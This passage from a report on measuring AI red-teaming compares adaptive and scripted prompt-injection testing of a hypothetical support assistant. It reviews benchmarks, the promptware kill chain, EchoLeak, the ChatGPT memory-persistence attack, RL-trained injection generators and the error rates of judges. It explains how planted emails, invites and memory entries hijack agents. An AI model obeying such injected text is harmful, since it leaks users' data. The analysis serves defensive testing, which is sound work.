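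The method with the highest success rate behind the filter asked a language model for a ranking, which used nearly 12,000 tokens per request. It used only slightly fewer tokens per success than the plain fixed order, and the simple bandit used far fewer than either. About 90% of the ranking model's input came from a cache, which providers usually charge less for, so the gap between the ranking method and the bandit would be smaller in money. The bandit's gain is also uncertain, since its success rate behind the filter varied by seven points depending on the order of the requests.

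Feedback became far more valuable when the experiment removed the past success rates. A random order then succeeded on 19% of requests against GPT-5.2 without the filter, and the bandit succeeded on 64%. The gain from feedback was 45 points over a random order and 0.6 points over a well-chosen one. Much of the disagreement about adaptive testing may come from the choice of baseline, because an adaptive tool will have a huge advantage over an arbitrary list of probes but may have almost none over a carefully ranked list.

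The large gains that Zymet and colleagues found fit this pattern, since their bandit started without a ranking and was compared only with random choice. However, both experiments tested models with harmful requests, and neither involved an application with documents, tools or several stages.

Damianakis and Psounis tested a setup closer to an application. Their main comparison used 949 AgentDojo scenarios and an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B, which is much easier to attack than Haiku 5.5. They set the budget by computation instead of attempts, because the most demanding attacker used 24 times as much computation per attempt as the least demanding. The budget included training before the attack.

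| Attacker | Preparation | Attempts per scenario | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | Comes with the benchmark | 1 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | None | 529 | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | Built a library of strategies against the same model | 32 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, reworking the fixed attack | None | 601 | 68.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | Trained an attack model against other targets | 41 | 84.1% |

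Every adaptive attacker did far better than the fixed attack. But the fixed attack had only one attempt, although the same computing budget would have allowed hundreds of repeats. If each repeat had an independent 10.4% chance of success, 17 of them would have matched the best result in the table. The actual success rate after 17 repeats would surely be lower, because the fixed attack fails every time in some scenarios. Nobody measured that rate, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from adapting.

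Much of the advantage came from preparation. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt and PIMiner 31.9%, before either had seen a reply in the scenario it was attacking. Strategy mattered too. With the same limit of 529 attempts, AutoPI broke 67.0% of scenarios when it kept reworking the fixed attack and 42.9% when it tried every technique on its list. Both strategies were adaptive, so whether the attacker used feedback can't explain the 24-point difference.

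### A fair trial on the support assistant

A fair trial would give every method the same application, goals, judge and total budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that attackers can share a dataset and a judge and still have unequal resources, because many studies leave each method with its original search settings. For the support assistant, the trial could compare the following methods.

| Method | What it sends | What changes between attempts |
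|---|---|---|
| Scripted battery | Many different prewritten tickets | The wording and technique, in a fixed order |
| Repeated sampling | The few most promising tickets, many times | Only the assistant's response |
| Blind rewording | New tickets from an attack model that can't see the responses | The wording |
| Adaptive rewording | New tickets from the same attack model, which now reads the responses | The wording, in reaction to the assistant |
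| Full routing | Tickets, planted documents and anything else in scope | The stage as well as the wording |

Blind rewording is an extra control for the possibility that adaptive rewording beats the scripted battery only because an attack model writes better tickets than the testers did. Comparing adaptive with blind rewording rules out that explanation, because they differ only in whether the attack model sees the responses. Comparing full routing with adaptive rewording then shows what the router adds.

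The budget should be in money and include the attack model, the judge and the router. Suppose a call to the assistant costs two cents and an adaptive attempt adds three cents for the other models. Ten dollars per goal then buys 500 scripted attempts or 200 adaptive ones. When success rates are low, an adaptive attempt must be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as a scripted one to find as much for the same money. The number of calls to the assistant is worth reporting too, since a real attacker may be limited by how many tickets one customer can send.

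Preparation needs a limit as well. Each method could get the same number of staff hours and a separate set of practice goals, after which the testers freeze everything and move on to the real goals. CAISI's use of tasks it had set aside is a good model. The scripted battery has to be strong, ordered by what worked on the practice goals. *LoopTrap* (2026), a study of attacks that keep agents from stopping, similarly compares its adaptive attack with the best fixed strategy for each agent and allows every method 20 episodes per task.

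The choice of goals could decide the result before the trial starts. To get an email sent outside the company, a method needs the assistant's confirmation code, and there is only a 0.05% chance that any of 500 prewritten tickets contains it. A method that copies the code from the assistant's response will win at any budget. Getting the account number into an ordinary reply requires nothing from an earlier response, so the winner is much harder to predict. The testers should report the two kinds of goal separately, because an average would mostly reflect how many of each they chose.

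The trial also needs many goals. If the true success rates were 40% and 60%, testers would need about 97 goals per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running every method on the same goals would usually reduce that number. Testers should also repeat each adaptive run several times, because a lucky early success can affect the rest of the run. They should reset the assistant between runs so that one method can't benefit from documents another has planted.

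The judge should ideally be equally accurate on every method, which the canary makes fairly easy. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend equal numbers of responses and a clear definition of success. For the support assistant, the most useful result would be a curve for each method showing the share of goals reached as the budget grows, because one method might be ahead after one dollar and another after ten.

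Nobody appears to have published a trial with all of these methods, but some studies include some of them. *RedCodeAgent* reports that its adaptive agent did better than running five simpler methods one after another. Other comparisons are hard to interpret because they use unequal numbers of tests. *SIRAJ* (2025) compares a fixed benchmark of 429 test cases with methods that each generated 1,920, so those methods would probably find more distinct failures even if they were no better per test.

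### A vendor's 1.5-fold claim

Companies that sell adaptive testing tools make the same kind of comparison. Help Net Security's *Vijil DART tests AI agents for security flaws and policy violations* describes a product with several attacking agents that change tactics between turns and between conversations. According to the announcement, DART's success rate on the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark was 1.5 times that of its closest competitor, and it did better on nine of 12 tasks.

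The announcement names the benchmark but not the competitor or the judge, and it doesn't give either success rate, the number of attempts or the cost. A ratio of 1.5 could mean 3% against 2% or 90% against 60%. It could also come entirely from more attempts. If each independent attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attack succeeds on 26% of goals with ten attempts and on 40% with 17, which is slightly more than 1.5 times as many. The missing number of attempts matters because, according to Help Net Security, DART retries as often as the user specifies.

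Winning nine of 12 tasks is weaker evidence than it sounds. If two tools were equally good and never tied, one of them would win at least nine tasks about 15% of the time. The announcement also claims that users will find more problems with DART than with tools that rely on static prompts. The benchmark result supports this claim only if the unnamed competitor relied on static prompts, and it may have been adaptive too.

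DART may well be better than its competitors, but a buyer can't tell from these figures. The company behind the support assistant could ask Vijil for both success rates and the number of attempts behind each. It could also test a copy of the assistant with DART and with its own best fixed tickets, giving each the same spending limit.

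## How much of real-world exploitation each method covers

Comparing the methods at equal cost shows which one reaches more of the goals the testers chose, but those goals may have little in common with what attackers do to deployed applications.

Nobody can measure what share of real-world exploitation a test covers, because nobody has a complete list of real attacks. Published attacks give some guidance. Most entered through a web page, email or file that the application read, and nearly half relied on something that persisted between uses. A test that only sends messages through a chat window will miss most of these attacks, whether or not it adapts to the replies.

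### Five meanings of coverage

Coverage is a fraction, so a claim about it needs a total to divide by. Testers use "coverage" for at least five different things, each with its own total.

| What the test covers | Question | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Input wording | How many different texts did the test send? | None, since possible wordings are endless |
| Attack techniques | How many ways of misleading the model did it try? | A list of known techniques |
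| Application states and tool paths | Which routes from an outsider's text to a tool did it use? | A map of the application |
| Attacker goals | Which kinds of harm did it attempt? | The company's list of harms |
| Complete chains | Which full attacks from the outside world did it reproduce? | A catalogue of known attacks |

Suppose the company compares two tests of the support assistant. One is the battery of 9,000 tickets built from 20 templates. The other is nine attempts at the three-stage chain, in which the testers learn the tools' names, influence a document and get the canary record sent out. The figures below are invented, apart from the number of texts.

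| Measure | Total | Scripted battery | Three-stage chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different texts | None | 1,800 | 9 |
| Techniques | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool paths | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Kinds of harm | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Published chains that fit the assistant | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The battery never plants a document, so a customer might still take over the assistant through an attachment, even if the company truthfully reports that the battery sent 1,800 attack texts and covered 60% of known techniques. Each of the battery's 15 goals was to extract a different record, so it tested only one kind of harm. Neither test checks whether a ticket can make the assistant delete data or lie to another customer.

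The adaptive chain covers half the tool paths but tries only two techniques on them, so a path that resisted them might still be exploitable with a third. A path counts as covered after a single use, so a coverage figure means little without the number of attempts.

The totals are only as accurate as the lists. If the developers forgot to document a calendar tool, the map has eight paths when it should have more, and a test can score 100% without touching the calendar.

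### The promptware kill chain

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known attempt to list complete attacks. It uses "promptware", a term already in use by 2024, to mean prompts that behave like malware. The paper divides an attack into seven stages and identifies which appear in 36 attacks and studies dated between February 2023 and January 2026. The counts below come from adding up the rows of its table.

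| Stage | What happens | Attacks with this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text gets the model to find out what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in stored data or the application's memory | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to an application already under control | 2 |
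| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other tools, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attack does its harm, such as stealing data | 36 |

The paper's abstract gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, and its introduction gives at least 15. Its tables support 22 (61%), 13 with four stages and nine with five. The figure of 15 matches the number of such attacks from 2025 and January 2026 alone. No attack had six or seven stages.

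Chains have become more common in the catalogue. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 later ones did. Applications also gained tools and memory over the same period, so attacks had more components to move through.

Every attack in the catalogue has the first and last stages, and nearly all have privilege escalation, so an attack usually needs only one more stage to reach four. In five of the 22 that do, the extra stage is an email, document or message that stays in place until the application retrieves it, which is how most indirect injections work. Without those five, the count falls to 17 of 36.

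Many of these attacks also need no adaptation while they run. Brodt and colleagues note that attackers often fix the later steps in advance for a specific application, which is presumably why reconnaissance appears only once. In a five-stage attack on Google Assistant, a calendar invitation contained everything the attacker needed. The assistant read the invitation when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user then thanked the assistant, it opened a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. Testers could replay this attack with one fixed invitation and two fixed user messages, and log which applications open.

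The same test would fail if it reset the assistant between the two messages. State matters even more in an October 2024 attack on ChatGPT, in which a web page planted an entry in the model's long-term memory. In each new conversation, that entry made ChatGPT fetch fresh instructions from a page the attacker controlled. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory can't find this attack, however its prompts are worded.

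Entry points are a bigger problem for simple scanners. In roughly 30 of the 36 attacks, the attack text arrived in something the application read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. A scanner that sends all its prompts as the user tests an entry point that only about five of these attacks used.

### Who gets into the catalogue

Brodt and colleagues call their 36 cases "prominent" and "popular" but don't say how they chose them. Twelve entries cite work by Johann Rehberger, who later attacked Claude Code. Three more come from papers co-written by Ben Nassi, who also co-wrote the catalogue, and those three are among the nine attacks with five stages. This isn't surprising, since both are productive researchers in a small field, but it means the catalogue partly reflects what a few skilled people choose to look for.

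Publication is also selective. A researcher can present a new five-stage attack at a conference, but the hundredth simple injection through a web page isn't new enough to present. Criminals have good reason to keep a working attack secret, whatever its length. The case that Brodt and colleagues call the first with real-world financial impact was one of the shorter ones, with three stages. The attacker used a direct message to make a cryptocurrency agent transfer about $47,000.

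A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let $q$ be the true share of attacks with four or more stages, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that a long and a short attack get into the catalogue. Since the catalogue has 22 long attacks and 14 short ones,

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \approx \frac{22}{14} \cdot \frac{b}{a}.$$

If long attacks are five times as likely as short ones to be included in the catalogue, their true share is about 24%. If they are half as likely, because the most capable attackers stay hidden, it is about 76%. The catalogue has no evidence that favours either estimate.

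The catalogue is therefore much more useful as a checklist than as a sample. The company can try to reproduce each attack that fits the support assistant, but reproducing half of them wouldn't necessarily mean that the tests cover half of the company's real risk.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

One entry that clearly fits is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) summarise it in *AgentRedBench* as a malicious email that caused the agent to leak a user's data without the user doing anything. Brodt and colleagues assign it four stages.

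The table shows which kind of test would have exposed each stage. The last three columns are inferred from this outline of the attack, and nobody ran these tests on Copilot. The stateful test has internal documents containing a canary, a mailbox that keeps its contents, and a log of everything that leaves the system.

| Stage | In EchoLeak | Scripted probe in the chat | Adaptive prompts in the chat | Stateful test |
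|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | An outsider's email entered Copilot's context | No | No | Yes |
| Privilege escalation | Copilot automatically mixed the email with other retrieved content | No | No | Yes |
| Persistence | The email waited in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it | No | No | Yes |
| Action on objective | Data left the company without a click | Only if a chat message can trigger the same leak | More likely, on the same condition | Yes |

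Adaptive chat prompts do almost as badly as scripted ones at finding weaknesses in how an application handles email from strangers, because rewriting chat messages doesn't test the email channel.

A stateful test doesn't have to adapt. The EchoLeak attacker didn't need to see Copilot's replies, so testers can reproduce the attack with a fixed email and a fixed user question. Once someone discloses such an attack, a script is enough to cover it, and the company can rerun that script after every update.

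Finding the attack in the first place, however, required discovering an email that Copilot would act on and a way to get the data out. Reacting to failed attempts should help with both. Adaptation therefore mainly affects which attacks testers discover. Whether a test can expose an attack at all depends on state and access. The support assistant's confirmation code is an exception, since no fixed script can supply it.

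### Attacks that cross between services

EchoLeak stayed within one company's products. Many agents now connect to services from several companies, so text that an outsider writes in one service can cause damage in another. AgentRedBench tests this with mock versions of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. Dingeto and Leeney, who work at StackOne, also introduce their own filter in the AgentRedBench paper.

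In each of the 215 main scenarios, a user makes an ordinary request and the agent reads text that an attack model has planted. The attack model gets up to five attempts and receives a judge's comments on the earlier ones. The attacks exploit requests that leave details unspecified. For instance, if the user asks the agent to reply to anything urgent but doesn't name an address, the planted text can supply one.

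Attacks at least partly succeeded in 32% of scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest rate of any model, and 81% on Gemini 3 Flash, the highest. These rates are upper bounds, because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those where the attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. Two kinds of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time on any model. In those scenarios, the user had set an explicit limit, such as changing only a ticket's description.

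A further 50 scenarios involve two services. An attack counts only if the agent reads planted text in one service and changes something in the other. Against Haiku 4.5, the only model tested on these scenarios, 34 of the 50 attacks succeeded with three attempts and no filter (68%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 80%). One appendix describes 49 such scenarios and leaves the experiments for later, which looks like text from an earlier draft. With 24 services, there are 552 ways to pick one to read from and another to write to, so the 50 scenarios cover 9% of the possible pairs.

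Dingeto and Leeney's filter provides some evidence that wording and tool paths need separate coverage. Trained only on attacks within single services, it caught 99% of planted texts in single services it hadn't trained on and 88% in the two-service runs. The texts apparently look much the same whether or not the damage crosses to another service. A scanner that connects the agent to one service at a time could therefore send every wording in the collection and still miss damage that crosses between services.

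These attacks cross services, but they aren't attack chains in the stricter sense, because the agent makes the whole crossing itself and the attacker needs nothing from the first service to reach the second. A fixed text could also trigger the crossing. Dingeto and Leeney compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 96 of the main scenarios, again using Haiku.

| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| One fixed text, sent once | 55% |
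| The same text, up to three times | 69% |
| Text rewritten after feedback, up to three times | 77% |

Rewriting the text added 8 percentage points over plain repetition, with a confidence interval of −4 to +21. For these attacks, connecting the second service probably matters more than rewriting the text.

### When adaptive search keeps finding the same trick

The main objection to adaptive testing is that it can settle on one technique. A search that is rewarded for successful attacks can keep scoring well by repeating whatever worked last time, and it can then report thousands of findings that all use the same technique.

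The *PIPETTE* study by He and colleagues tested two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompt injections. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith compromised 69% of 560 simulated tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 33% and produced 4,282.

The researchers then used each collection to retrain the target to resist attacks. They tested each retrained model on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three kinds of attack that the retraining hadn't included, and recorded the worst of the three outcomes. They repeated this with a Llama model and used two methods of retraining. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack. Supervised training teaches it to copy what it did when there was no attack.

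| Model and retraining method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but only the first row has a sizeable gap. If the two collections were equally good and the tests independent, a gap of at least eight tasks would occur about one time in ten. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen model.

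The retraining method made a bigger difference than the choice of attack collection. With the same 7,132 attacks, supervised training cut hijacked tasks from 19 to 5, though the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks. The study is therefore weak evidence that a larger collection makes a defence worse, but better evidence that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how much they cover.

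He and colleagues think the attacks were too similar. Both tools include a mechanism meant to encourage variety, but it measures variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. One trick that a tool could reuse across tasks was to tell the agent that the user's task was already finished.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack misled the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques, and another model scored how fully those techniques explained a set of new attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer and PISmith kept finding successful attacks but few new techniques. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped improving early on.

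PIPETTE's remedy is to give the attack model an extra reward for new techniques:

$$r = \text{success} \times (1 - E).$$

Here success is 1 or 0, and $E$ is the share of the attack that known techniques explain. A reworded copy of an old attack has an $E$ near 1 and gets almost no extra reward. A failed attack gets no reward, so the model can't get the reward by writing text that is new but doesn't work.

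With this reward, the coverage score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.6. Reinforcement learning on the new attacks left the model open to hijacking on eight of the 40 tasks, and supervised training left it open on one. These were the best results for that model. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody has compared the grading model's coverage judgements with human ones, and the new attacks in that test all came from one family. The collections also differed in size and in how the tools gathered them. He et al. say they haven't established that low coverage of techniques is the only cause.

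Another approach lets the target improve during the search. *PISmith* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an OpenAI system that trains an attack model and several defending models at the same time. Old attacks stop working as the defenders improve, which pushes the attacker to find new ones. PIPETTE attacks an unchanging target, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after retraining.

A company doesn't need to retrain anything to have this problem. Suppose an adaptive test of the support assistant reports 200 successful tickets, of which 180 use the same technique and the other 20 are spread evenly over four more. If $p_i$ is the share of findings that use technique $i$, a standard measure of the effective number of techniques is

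$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

For the 200 tickets, $D$ is about 1.2 because nearly all the successes used one of five techniques. Another test with only 40 findings, spread evenly over the same five techniques, has a $D$ of 5.

But grouping findings by technique alone can hide problems. If the same technique works through a ticket and through an attachment, fixing the ticket route may leave the attachment route open. The company should group findings by technique, path and harm, and use the raw count only to record how often the attacks in each group succeeded.

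### Planting weaknesses to measure the share found

All of these measures compare a test with a list of things somebody already knows about. To measure what share of weaknesses a method finds, someone outside the test team can add a known number of weaknesses to a copy of the support assistant, give each its own canary, and not tell the testers what or where they are.

Suppose there are 20 planted weaknesses. Fifteen each take a single ticket to trigger, and the other five need several stages. The scripted battery finds 12 of the 15 and none of the five, or 60% overall. With only 20 weaknesses, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 39% to 78%.

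It is tempting to apply this share to the real weaknesses. If the battery also found nine that nobody had planted, the estimated total would be

$$\frac{9}{0.6} = 15,$$

which leaves six undiscovered. That is correct only if the unknown weaknesses are as easy to find as the planted ones.

A wrong assumption about the mix of weaknesses is enough to ruin the estimate. The battery found 80% of the single-ticket weaknesses and none of the multi-stage ones. If only a quarter of the real weaknesses are single-ticket, it finds $0.8 \times 0.25 = 20\%$ of all real weaknesses. The nine discoveries then imply a total of 45, with 36 still undiscovered instead of six. Nobody knows the real mix, because measuring it would require finding the weaknesses first.

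People also plant weaknesses that they can imagine and easily build. Removing a permission check takes a minute. A model's tendency to trust text that looks like an internal work note is much harder to plant, because it comes from training. Testers can imitate it by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the assistant to trust such notes, but the imitation may be far easier to exploit than a real weakness. Planted weaknesses can also interact, for instance when one lets testers reach another that they would not otherwise have reached.

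Planting weaknesses is more reliable for comparing two methods, as long as the results are reported separately for each kind. If an adaptive chain finds four of the five multi-stage weaknesses and the battery finds none, the company has evidence that the chain is better at finding that kind. Planting can also reveal a broken test. When the battery misses a weakness that one of its tickets should trigger, the likely cause is a fault in the setup, such as a detector that isn't reading the email log.

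## How to tell whether a reported finding is real

A faulty detector can report a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a successful one (a false negative). For the support assistant, a false positive might waste an afternoon of the developers' time, while a false negative could leave customer records exposed for months.

### Six kinds of judge

Suppose the rule is still that the canary record must never leave the company. Each kind of judge can miss a real violation or report one that didn't happen.

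| Kind of judge | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| String match on the reply | The assistant refuses to give out "the account number", and the script counts the phrase as a leak | The assistant spells the number out in words |
| Trained classifier | The assistant's refusal mentions stolen data, and the classifier reacts to the topic | A polite email contains the record and looks like ordinary business |
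| Language model | The assistant claims to have emailed the record but never called the tool | The reply opens with a refusal and then gives the record, and the model counts only the refusal |
| Inspection of application state | The log shows a call to the email tool, but the message is still a draft awaiting confirmation | The record leaves in the web address of an image, which the inspection doesn't cover |
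| Canary receipt | The attacker's ticket already contained the account number, and the assistant's email quoted it | The assistant leaks the invented customer's name and address without the number |
| Human review | A reviewer mistakes a record that the assistant made up for the real one | A tired reviewer skims the 300th trace and overlooks an outgoing email |

String matches and classifiers normally check only the assistant's text, as do many language-model judges. Inspecting the application's state, or checking whether the canary reaches an outside mailbox, gives much better evidence of a leak. Neither method helps with a rule about wording, such as never insulting a customer, because the reply itself is the violation and a person or program has to read it.

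### From the measured rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. If a share $a$ of all attempts really succeed, the judge correctly counts TPR × $a$ of them and wrongly adds FPR × $(1-a)$. The expected measured success rate is therefore

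$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a).$$

Suppose the testers send 1,000 tickets, of which 50 work, and use a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The judge classifies 90% of the tickets correctly, but it counts 95 of the 950 failures as successes, along with 45 of the 50 real successes. The measured success rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate of 5%, and only 45 of the 140 reported successes (32%) are real.

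False positives matter more as an application improves. If 90% of the successes a judge reports are real when half of all attacks work, only 8% of those the same judge reports will be real when one attack in a hundred works. A company that fixes its worst weaknesses and keeps its old judge will spend more of its time on false alarms.

Testers who know both error rates can work backwards:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

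For the 14% above, this gives 5% again. But the error rates are estimates. If people check 100 failed attacks and find that the judge wrongly counted ten as successes, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR runs from about 6% to 17%. A measured rate of 14% is then consistent with any true rate from zero to about 10%. For a fairly secure application, the correction can't replace checking the reported successes one by one.

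Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. In their example, half of all attacks succeed on each system and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, a difference that the accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

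In practice, a judge's error rate can depend on the target model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook a typical safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The error rate can also depend on the attack. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may be more likely to produce confused replies, which some judges wrongly count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. For the support assistant, people could label one sample of scripted tickets and another of adaptive ones.

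### Errors that people found by checking

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on four models and labelled 1,045 responses by hand. They tested 2024 versions, so the figures don't describe the current tools. Garak had the largest errors. On one category of attack against the model Command R, it reported a 23% success rate with a margin of error of 26 points. The researchers equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They labelled only responses with a clear outcome, so the error rate on all responses was probably higher.

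Some of the mistakes were very simple. One string match counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal in a response that offered to produce unethical content. Another required a name followed by a colon, so it missed a success in which the model left out the colon. Language-model judges were the most reliable on average, but one identified forbidden information in part of a response and still counted the attack as a failure because another part was a refusal.

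Researchers often don't say what they count as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge model.

Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses, which came from two Llama models under one attack. One of the researchers labelled 48 of the responses (4.6%) as successes. The table compares four of the judges with those labels. Its last two columns are calculated from the error counts.

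| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures counted, of 992 | Measured rate | Reported successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String match on refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 22% |

Of these four, OpenAI Moderation had the measured rate closest to 4.6%, because its false alarms roughly cancelled out its misses. Of the 58 successes it reported, 45 were wrong. A company that checked only whether the overall rate looked plausible wouldn't notice these errors, and its developers would investigate all 58 conversations.

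The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's, a difference well within chance. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama-3 wrote. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, because it flagged many of Llama-3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

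Some disagreements between judges were not errors. When an attack asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The same kind of question arises if a ticket gets the support assistant to invent a customer record and email it out. The assistant has obeyed the attacker, but no customer's data has left the company. Whether this counts as a success depends on the written rule, so testers should settle its wording before they see any results.

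The reported success rate also depends on the cutoff for success. One of the judges scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

One person assigned the labels and the models are old, so the exact figures matter less than how much the judges' results differed. But all eight judges rated a second attack, which disables refusals inside the model, as far stronger than the first. A mediocre judge can detect a difference that large, but it can't reliably rank two systems a few points apart.

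### Why agreement between judges proves little

One remedy is to use several judges to choose which responses people read, which can save a lot of work. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and at least one judge flagged 122. People reading only those 122 would have found at least 45 of the 48 successes, because Llama Guard 3 alone missed only three.

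Using their agreement as proof is much riskier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes testing five attacks on four open models with 100 harmful requests. People labelled 6,642 of the responses that one judge had marked harmful, and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The labellers counted a response as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so strict labelling doesn't explain the low share.

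The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average these judges did only slightly better than chance. They would probably do better on ordinary responses, because the subset contained only responses that the first judge had flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals. But these judges were unreliable on flagged responses, where a company most needs a second opinion.

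The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time when the other three were all wrong. For some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually disagreed with the human labels. Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the judges share. This makes the high agreement that Wan and colleagues found less reassuring, since most of it presumably came from plain refusals.

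Low agreement between judges can be harmless. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score 112 replies from 15 conversations on a five-point scale. Any two judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't affect whether the attack worked. All three judges agreed on each of the four reported jailbreaks. The sample is tiny and nobody compared the scores with human labels, so this doesn't show that the four verdicts were correct. But it does suggest measuring agreement on whether the attack worked rather than on a finer scale.

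Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should also save its instructions with the results, because rewording them between runs can change how the judge behaves. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), in a benchmark of 12 models, changing only the judge's prompt template could shift its resistance to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points.

### How an adaptive search collects false successes

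Suppose the support assistant is completely secure and the judge has an FPR of 0.1. The chance of at least one false success in 20 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

This is equally true of 20 scripted tickets, but a scripted battery continues through its list regardless, so a false success adds one wrong entry to the report. In an adaptive test, the attack model may write more tickets like the one that supposedly worked, and a router may start the next stage with a tool name or document that doesn't exist.

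In a chain, false successes can lead the software to report a complete attack when none succeeded. If each of the three stages against the secure assistant gets up to 20 tries with this judge, and the errors are independent, the software will report a full chain about 68% of the time ($0.88^3$). The report would look convincing because it would contain evidence for every stage.

A search that learns from a judge's verdicts can also drift towards the judge's mistakes, as Zymet and colleagues' bandit might have done. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a judge's scores directly to improve its text. Another, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. As the attacks progressed, people generally didn't rate the responses as more harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success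 rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several reported successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If each reported success independently has a 22% chance of being real, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of ten is real. But if the assistant is secure, all ten will be false, and testers can't tell these cases apart without a better check, such as a canary receipt for data leaks. If a canary receipt gave a false alarm only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one false success in 20 attempts would fall from 88% to 2%.

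### When the attacker exploits the scoring

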